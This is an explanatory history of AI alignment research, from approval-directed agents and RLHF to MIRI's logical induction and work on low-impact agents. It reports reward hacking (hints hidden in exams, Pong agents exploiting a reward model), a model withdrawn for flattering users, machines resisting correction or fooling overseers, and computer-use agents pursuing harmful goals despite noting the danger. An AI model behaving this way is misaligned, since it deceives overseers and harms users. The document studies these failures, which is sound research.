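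Evans and colleagues checked whether such conclusions were sensible by asking people to judge the same routes. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this may not have been a majority of people in general. The evidence on explanations is better. The 120 people who rated possible reasons for Alice's and Beth's routes gave the highest marks to yielding to temptation and avoiding it. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program reasons as people do, and they could all be wrong about Alice.

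### Approval instead of goals

In 2014 Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, questioned whether a machine needs a goal at all. He proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer judges the machine's next action and never has to specify which futures are good. If asked to play chess, the agent makes the moves its overseer would think good, even if it could find better ones.

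Christiano accepted that loss because he expected mistakes to do less harm. A powerful machine with slightly the wrong goal would resist correction, but he thought a careless overseer would only produce a machine that worked half-heartedly, which somebody would soon notice. Programmers would also not have to give the machine a final goal and get it right on the first attempt, because the overseer could approve changes to the design, including a switch to a wiser overseer.

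The overseer must still choose ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent estimates a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse but expects its overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to a detour in either case, the detour has the higher expected rating and the agent takes it.

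The proposal depends on the overseer being hard to fool. A machine that searches through enough possible actions may find one whose description persuades the overseer to approve of something terrible. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having earlier machines help people judge later ones, so that overseers and machines improved together. According to his account on an Arbital page, Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained to predict human approval might form a general rule, such as "people approve of whatever maximises utility", with its own idea of utility. Following that rule in a new situation, it might kill its users. Christiano's argument that failures would be mild assumes that a machine's mistakes about approval are shallow, and Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to doubt this.

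The approach also needs a lot of human attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed the shortage of such attention as one of its five research problems, under the name "scalable oversight".

A later training method, described in *MONA* (2025), uses approval in a similar way. It trains each step only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's opinion of how useful that step will be later. If a program writes an exam today and sits it tomorrow, ordinary reinforcement learning would reward it for hiding hints in the questions, because the hints raise tomorrow's mark. With the *MONA* method, tomorrow's mark has no effect on how the program learns to write questions. The program could still write questions that merely look good to the overseer, but *MONA* treats such single-step cheating as the easier problem.

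### Can values be separated from mistakes?

Evans and colleagues had chosen which kinds of error to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn without such choices, even if it could predict everything a person would ever do. They modelled a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

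Alice's visit to the doughnut shop fits at least four such pairs:

- She prefers the café, and temptation sometimes defeats her.
- She values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and does it perfectly.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever her values are.
- She has the opposite of the values in the first pair, and her planner always works against them.

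Every pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot show which pair is right. For any reward function, some planner would produce her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that do not know the true reward. Whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

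When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The second and third pairs need little more than a description of Alice's behaviour, which every pair must contain in some form. The fourth needs only two more minus signs than the first. A preference for short programs therefore cannot rule out the perverse explanations and may well favour them.

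They were less certain that the sensible explanation is longer, and offered this as a conjecture. They thought it would be longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and in which situations, and because people disagree even about what counts as rational. In an experiment from the 1970s, some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing arguments for the other one.

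The conclusion resembles David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or which values are likely.

They gave the best reply themselves. People constantly judge one another's wishes and errors, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that a designer could discover and build in. For example, if Alice complains as she leaves the shop that she should have gone to the café, her complaint would help a machine that treats sincere regret as evidence of a mistake. Treating regret this way is a normative assumption, but few people would reject it. The theorem shows that a machine needs some assumptions, but not how many.

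Attempts to infer preferences with few assumptions about human biases have had limited success. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate a person's planner, including the person's biases. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. They recommended combining data with what people already know about human biases.

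Biases can even make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone has to pass near a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward she prefers, so an observer can't learn her preference from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so the observer can infer her preference if he knows she is an optimist.

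### Learning from comparisons

By 2017 Christiano had joined OpenAI, where he worked with colleagues there and at DeepMind on a method that asked much less of people. Someone who cannot steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on such judgements in a repeating cycle:

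1. The agent acts, and the program picks out pairs of video clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip in each pair is better, or that they are equal.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.

The reward model uses the same formula as the example of the commuter choosing a road. If it scores one clip at 3 and another at 2, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73. When people's choices differ from its predictions, training changes the scores. The team also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers this prediction to about 0.71. To save human effort, the team trained three reward models and mostly asked people about pairs of clips for which the models'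 predictions differed.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of *Qbert*, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, they beat one standard method that used the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The backflip, for which nobody had a reward function, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

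The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When it collected them all at the start, some agents playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. These agents were exploiting a reward model that had captured only part of the aim.

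Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a case of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. The method leaves out most of what made that game interesting, since the program chooses the questions and does not model the person as a teacher. It also assumes that people's mistakes are random, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

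### From backflips to chatbots

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme for making agents that act as their users intend. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, and then ChatGPT. In this method, the language model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then rank several of its answers to the same question, a reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty for diverging far from the original model limits how much the language model can exploit errors in the scoring.

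People usually rate an answer without seeing what happens after a user acts on it. In this respect, the resulting chatbot is closer to Christiano's approval-directed agent than to a machine with a goal in the world. Like that agent, it depends on its overseers' judgment. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model cannot detect the mistake, and the language model learns to sound confident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

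Another limit comes from combining many people's preferences into one score. If 60 per cent of raters prefer blunt answers and 40 per cent prefer gentle ones, the formula gives blunt answers a lead of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.4 points. An agent that maximises the score will be blunt with everyone, unless the reward model can tell which users prefer gentle answers.

Raters also struggle to judge long pieces of work. By 2025 companies were training models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics with known answers and programs that must pass tests. This avoids human error but brings back the written reward function and the risk that a model will satisfy the test without doing the task.

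People's preferences are also hard to infer while they are still learning how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, in which an observer watches a beginner improve and tries to infer what the beginner wants. The team, which includes Russell, proved that some methods succeed under certain assumptions about how the beginner learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

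## The mathematical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013–2016

MIRI's researchers began by asking what it would mean for any machine, however it was built, to reason and decide reliably. They thought somebody should answer this before anyone built a machine more capable than people. Their question was more basic than those studied by Russell, Christiano and their colleagues, who built on learning methods that engineers could already run.

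The institute made mathematics its main work in 2013, after years spent largely on publicising the danger. At first it held workshops but had written down few of the problems. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Holden Karnofsky in October 2013 that he needed to describe the open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps by drafting them on Facebook. A proper list followed in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) names six supporting papers, including "Corrigibility".

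### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that testing could not make a very capable machine trustworthy. Their example was a program that Bird and Layzell had designed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant. A more capable machine would find stranger solutions, and some of them might appear only after testing.

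Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact description of the problem that a generally intelligent machine should solve, and they used chess to illustrate the idea. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton could not be a pure machine, because no move follows necessarily from a chess position the way each step in arithmetic follows from the last. The automaton was indeed a fraud, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a branching tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description gives programmers an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find an equivalent for general intelligence.

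Chess is a favourable example because its rules define a win exactly. The two also conceded that engineers have often built things first and explained them later, as with much of deep learning. They claimed only that some theory must come first when a mistake could kill people.

The institute's researchers chose problems that they could start on at once and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, for example, because many researchers were already working on it. They also looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to a machine. An AI system with a reason to deceive its programmers might do good work on computer vision, but they could not safely rely on it to design its own safeguards.

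### Four problems

One problem was how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Ring and Orseau had adapted, uses the same weighting to choose actions. Both are treated as separate from their environment and exchange signals with it. A real computer is part of its environment, so it can overheat, and its model of the world has to include the computer itself. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should replace Solomonoff's theory for such a machine.

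They also asked how such an agent could keep its goal when its model of the world changed. A machine told to make diamond might start by defining diamond in terms of carbon atoms. If it later adopts a quantum theory in which nothing corresponds neatly to those atoms, it needs some way to identify diamond in its new model.

A second problem was defining what makes a decision good. The usual advice is to work out what would happen after each possible action and choose the action with the best outcome. But a deterministic program will take only one action, so it has to reason about cases in which its own code produces an output that it does not in fact produce. This causes trouble when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. For illustration, each player might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator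 gets 0. A program that treats the copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns an extra point whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating.

Treating the two choices as linked solves this case, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how far the link extends. If the other program makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time, cooperation seems to be worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points and defection 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. That calculation assumes that the match would still hold if the first program chose differently, and nobody had a general theory of when that assumption holds. Soares and Fallenstein thought updateless decision theory, proposed by the computer engineer Wei Dai, was a promising start.

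The third problem was uncertainty about logic. You might know the exact design of an elaborate machine of ramps and levers and still be unable to say where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Any true statement about the digits of pi follows from basic arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion, noticed this difficulty in 1950.

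The last problem was how a machine could check its design for a more capable successor. It could not work out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be more capable. It would have to trust the successor on general grounds. Soares and Fallenstein called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the successor problem using "tiling" agents, which approve building agents much like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper in 2013, credits two workshops with refining the work. Christiano took part in the first.

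A hypothetical parent program acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Its task is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The parent cannot predict which actions the successor will take, but the successor will have a safety proof for each one. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the parent would have to rely on the principle that whatever the successor can prove is true.

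Löb's theorem rules out that last step. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove such a guarantee only for individual statements that it can already prove.

In symbols, let T be the shared set of axioms, T ⊢ P mean that T proves P, and □P be the statement "T proves P", written in T's own language. The theorem is:

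if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

To approve its successor in general, the parent needs the following for every action a:

T ⊢ (□Safe(a) → Safe(a))

Löb's theorem would then imply T ⊢ Safe(a) for every action a, including setting off a bomb. If the axioms are sound, they cannot prove this, so the parent cannot prove what it needs.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P":

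1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it has proved L, and from these two facts it proves P. T can follow this reasoning, so T ⊢ (□L → □P).
2. By assumption T ⊢ (□P → P), so T ⊢ (□L → P).
3. But "□L → P" is what L states, so T proves L.
4. T can therefore prove □L, and step 2 gives P.

A parent program can avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But the successor must then give its own successor still weaker axioms. A program that starts with a hundred levels of axioms, each able to prove the next one down sound, runs out after a hundred generations. Yampolskiy and Fox had wanted a safeguard that would last for thousands of generations.

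The same theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that they do cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this idea in 2014, and Soares and Fallenstein cited it as progress on decision theory because such programs can cooperate without letting a defector exploit them.

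Nobody builds AI systems that wait for a proof before they act, so the obstacle might not matter outside logic. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein answered that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early attempts to combine probability with logic. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with the observation but note that he did not show that probabilistic agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. They sketched basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility. The obstacle now seems to limit one style of reasoning rather than self-improving machines in general.

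### A market in mathematical statements

MIRI's best-known result addressed the third problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) described an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising it. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent.

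A slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proved statements each day. Traders are computer programs that use the prices to choose what to buy and sell. A trader's computing time can grow as the days pass, but on day n it must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ steps.

The value of a trader's holdings depends on which statements are true, and nobody knows that yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore valued them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that basic logic and the day's list of theorems still allow. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader can do this. In other words, for every trader with polynomial computing time:

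if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount, it never rises above some other fixed amount

A market that always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents fails the test. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 11. By the end of day 10 the trader has spent $5, which is the most it can lose. On day 11 its shares become worth $1 each, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on.

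A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two statements holds, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, the trader can buy ten of each for $5. Together, the shares must be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true.

### A distant digit of pi

A series of statements such as "this digit of pi is a 7" might concern digits so far out that no trader can compute them in time. Each is already true or false, but a sensible price before the calculation is about 10 cents, because a tenth of digits should be 7s.

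If the market charged 5 cents, a trader could buy shares in 100 such statements for $5. About ten would prove true and pay $10 in total, for a gain of $5. If the price were 15 cents, a trader could sell 100 shares for $15 and pay out about $10. The trader can repeat this for later digits and limit its losses by holding few unsettled shares at a time. Any lasting gap between the price and 10 cents would therefore allow unlimited profit. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth such statement on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the prover has had time to compute a digit, the price of the statement about it moves towards $0 or $1.

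The argument assumes that no efficient trader can predict these digits better than chance, which nobody has proved for pi. If somebody found a quick method, a trader could use it, and the prices would change to reflect it.

### How the algorithm works, and what it can do

The algorithm works through a list of all possible traders, admitting one more each day. It gives each trader a range of budgets, stops any trade that could lose more than the budget, and gives traders further down the list less weight. It then combines them into one large trader and looks for prices at which this trader can gain at most a tiny amount that day. These amounts add up to a finite total, so the large trader cannot exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit it, the large trader could too, so no trader on the list can.

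Prices and trades depend on each other, which could cause a paradox. For example, the statement "the market will price this statement below 80 cents on day n" is true if the price is below 80 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The market price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

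The team listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. In the long run, the prices settle and obey the laws of probability. If the prices for a series of statements keep returning to about 80 cents, about 80 per cent of those statements are true, provided that the proportion of true statements settles.

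A logical inductor also learns patterns before anyone can prove them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run. Eventually, on day n the inductor assigns a high probability to the nth output being one of these numbers, even if the prover will need centuries to check it. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

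One of the ten properties bears on the obstacle from Löb's theorem. When a logical inductor estimates the probability of a statement on the assumption that it will later consider the statement more than 95 per cent likely, the estimate is, roughly speaking, at least 95 per cent. It can therefore trust its own future reasoning without contradiction, which the parent program could not do. However, this trust covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, whereas the parent needed to trust the actions of a new machine, and a logical inductor takes no actions.

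### Why nobody runs it

Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has to simulate an ever-growing number of traders, most of them useless. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first billion days. No algorithm can calculate in general how long the price of a provable statement will take to come close to $1, because it could then also determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible.

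The owner also cannot direct the market to a particular question. Someone who wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would have to wait while the market priced everything else too.

The team hoped that the algorithm would be useful in the way Solomonoff's predictor had been. Nobody can run that predictor either, but its principle of combining many forecasters and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. Theorists still value the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

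### The dispute over its value

Karnofsky had doubted the institute's work since before the mathematical programme began. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he judged its claims about the importance of its work wrong and poorly argued, and thought the work might even increase the risk from AI. He also criticised its organisation and staff. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, replied that some objections were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the others were mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. He included Karnofsky's proposal for "tool" AI, which would leave all decisions to people, among the mistakes. Karnofsky counted the candour of this reply in the institute's favour.

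Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on the size of the stakes. By that argument, a donation with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people saves eight lives on average, and so is better than a donation to most charities. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, which can justify almost any project whose backers promise enough. In 2012 he had noted that the institute's representatives did not rely on it either.

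By 2016 he was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which commissioned an unusually thorough review before deciding on a grant to MIRI. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed four of them. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed the fifth, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

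The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's summary compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for making a grant included its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work on the problem of aligning machines, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

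MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If that was right, their verdict was only weak evidence of little progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time when there had been little progress and 80 per cent of the time when there had been a lot, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of little progress only from 50 to 53 per cent. But a donor has good reason to worry about research whose success qualified outsiders cannot recognise, and the prediction does not resolve the doubts about relevance.

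MIRI (2016) publicly welcomed the money as its largest grant to date and planned to double its research team again. It published "Logical Induction" the same month. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed that paper very favourably. In 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years, though its view of the arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little.

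Events so far support the reviewers' view of the programme's relevance. Deep learning produced the most capable systems of the following decade, and their developers did not need a theory of logical uncertainty to build them or to make them follow instructions. The strongest reply on MIRI's behalf is that these developers still cannot explain why their systems should behave well in untested situations, and Soares and Fallenstein had said that theory was needed to explain this. That is a good reason to want a theory, but it is not evidence that MIRI's work would have provided the explanation.

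### From mathematics to politics

MIRI had already begun to hedge in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda, on systems descended from the machine learning of the day. It retitled the first, originally *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, to distinguish the two. The new agenda's questions included how a classifier could detect that its training examples fit more than one rule and then ask a person which was meant, and how to make a machine pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. Open Philanthropy thought it might come to prefer this work, but that MIRI had less of an advantage over other researchers in it. Several of the people behind the second agenda soon left or moved to other projects.

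In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private, and in late 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed to produce the results it had hoped for. In January 2021 MIRI still described its work as "foundational mathematical research", but its leaders were losing confidence that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs.

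In January 2024 MIRI formally put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations researchers left later that year. The institute had set out in 2000 to build superintelligence, but by 2025 it wanted governments to stop anyone from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published that September.

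## Accidents in machine learning systems: the research agenda of 2016

In June 2016, a month after MIRI announced its second agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed another approach. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. The paper started with the learning systems that engineers were already building and described five problems that researchers could immediately study by experiment.

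### Why they set superintelligence aside

Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had concerned superintelligent machines with the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues thought that the argument for safety research did not need such extreme cases, which could lead to vague speculation, as some critics had complained. A program that runs a power grid can cause a disaster without being cleverer than people. They admitted that the risk of larger accidents was hard to judge, but they expected research on practical faults to be useful however large that risk was. They also warned that small accidents could make the public lose trust in the technology, with good reason.

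"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only roughly, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It argued that such accidents would matter more as reinforcement learning spread and as agents worked in more complex environments with less supervision. A speech program that gets a word wrong does little harm, but a machine controlling an industrial process may do damage that people cannot correct in time.

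"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office, and sorted them by the stage of design at which the fault arises.

| Problem | Where the fault arises | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy, unintended solution | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees it |
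| Scalable oversight | The right objective costs too much to check often | Throw out a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| Safe exploration | Learning requires risky trials | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Training conditions differ from those in use | Clean an office with harsh factory chemicals |

Other researchers adopted the list. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied all five headings to programs that improve by a process like natural selection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases to find aspects that the definitions did not cover. The list sorts accidents by the stage of technical design at fault, so it does not cover those that happen because, for example, a hospital bought a sound program and never trained its staff to use it.

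### Measuring a robot's impact

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for the extra time it takes to go round a vase. It earns 10 points if it knocks the vase over and 9 if it goes round. The designer could subtract points for breaking vases, but the room also has sockets, walls and laptops, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general remedy. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting, so a solution for one task might work for others.

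They first considered an impact penalty:

score = task reward − μ × change to the surroundings

The multiplier μ sets how much the robot should give up to avoid causing change. If each altered object counts as 1 and μ is 2, breaking the vase leaves the robot with 10 − 2 = 8 points, so it goes round and earns 9. (Moving the box itself does not count.)

A penalty for change works only if the designer can measure change. The simplest way is to compare the room now with the room at the start, but this also penalises the robot for changes that people make. If someone picks up her coffee to drink it, the robot will lose 2 points when the cup is empty unless it takes the cup away from her. A robot with this penalty would try to keep everything as it was, and would treat people as a source of disturbance.

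A better measure compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. The woman would have drunk her coffee anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. Breaking the vase still loses the robot 2 points, because the vase would otherwise have survived. But standing still can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while lifting a heavy box may drop it. Designers could instead use a slow, safe way of doing the job as the comparison, if they already had one.

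Both measures also depend on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description includes the position of every blade, but not at all if it includes only whether the fan is on.

Another approach was to penalise the robot for getting into a position where it could do harm, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what happens next, but it measures control rather than the size of the consequences. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or leave it alone. A robot has a great deal of empowerment if someone writes down everything it does, even if the notes are harmless. A robot could also lower its empowerment by smashing a vase now,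 which removes the option of breaking it later.

### Low impact for powerful machines

Stuart Armstrong had been working on the same idea for much more capable machines. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper dated 2015 (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), he and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein compared the world in which an AI runs with one in which it never starts. To make the second world possible, the start signal would pass through a wire with a tiny chance of failing.

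Every action moves some atoms, and the effects spread for ever, so Armstrong and Levinstein needed a way to ignore changes that don't matter. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact is then

R = largest difference, over all combinations of these facts, between the combination's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off

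For example, if one combination has a probability of 2 per cent without the AI and 5 per cent with it, and no other combination's probability changes by more, R is 0.03. An AI that converted the Earth into paperclips would change the probabilities of nearly everything. Suppose instead that an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then swings a close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly change.

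If the penalty is strict enough, the machine does nothing. Its owners could gradually reduce the penalty's weight, μ, until the machine did something useful, but they would not know how far apart the useful and dangerous settings were. The machine could do nothing through a million reductions, and the next could skip the useful range and make it dangerous. There might be no useful range, because news that the AI had done anything could influence politics and later research.

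Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to permit one particular large effect. In one example, people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser that needs two coordinates to aim. They ask one AI for each coordinate, and each AI reasons as if the other were switched off. On that assumption the laser will miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. The scheme works only while neither AI can find out about the other. If two robots designed this way met, they would have to keep reasoning as if they hadn't, and nobody could predict what they would do.

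Several machines that each have little impact might have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a fix for this, but they pointed out that people stop fixing a design when they can't think of more objections, and the design may still be far from safe.

### Side effects since 2016

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued that side effects matter because people may want to use the same surroundings for something else, such as putting flowers in a vase that an agent might break. Their agent earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and a task counts for less the more steps it would take. With a discount factor of 0.9, a flower-arranging task that takes five steps is worth 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 if the vase is intact and nothing if it is broken.

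On its own, this reward would make an agent take food away from someone who was eating it, because a future task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by giving no credit for tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing. The resulting incentive is the same, in a world without chance, as a penalty of

max(0, value of the future task by default − its value now)

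If the agent breaks the vase, the penalty is 0.59. If a person eats the food, there is no penalty because the food's default value is already 0.

It also matters when the comparison starts. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Some earlier methods compared each step with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so those methods gave the agent no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, when the door was shut. Their method worked in small simulated grids, but they left open how to define "doing nothing" elsewhere. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed such proposals in *Low-impact agency* and still found a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

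By 2025, companies were selling agents that operate a computer, so the concern was damage to people's files and accounts rather than broken vases. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes agents that concentrated on where to click without considering whether they should act. Some stated the danger in their written reasoning and carried on. Others accepted that a goal was harmful or impossible but justified pursuing it because the user had asked. Some of the tasks were dangerous in themselves, such as research on explosives, so the study tested more than side effects. But the results suggest that the difficulty has changed since 2016, when researchers wanted a mathematical definition of damage because their robots had no concept of it. A language model can often describe the damage, and its developers have to make that knowledge affect what it does.

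*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) acknowledges that agents may make unintended changes or take destructive actions even when the user means no harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes how to search for such failures automatically, using a language model to find ways an innocent instruction might lead to serious damage.

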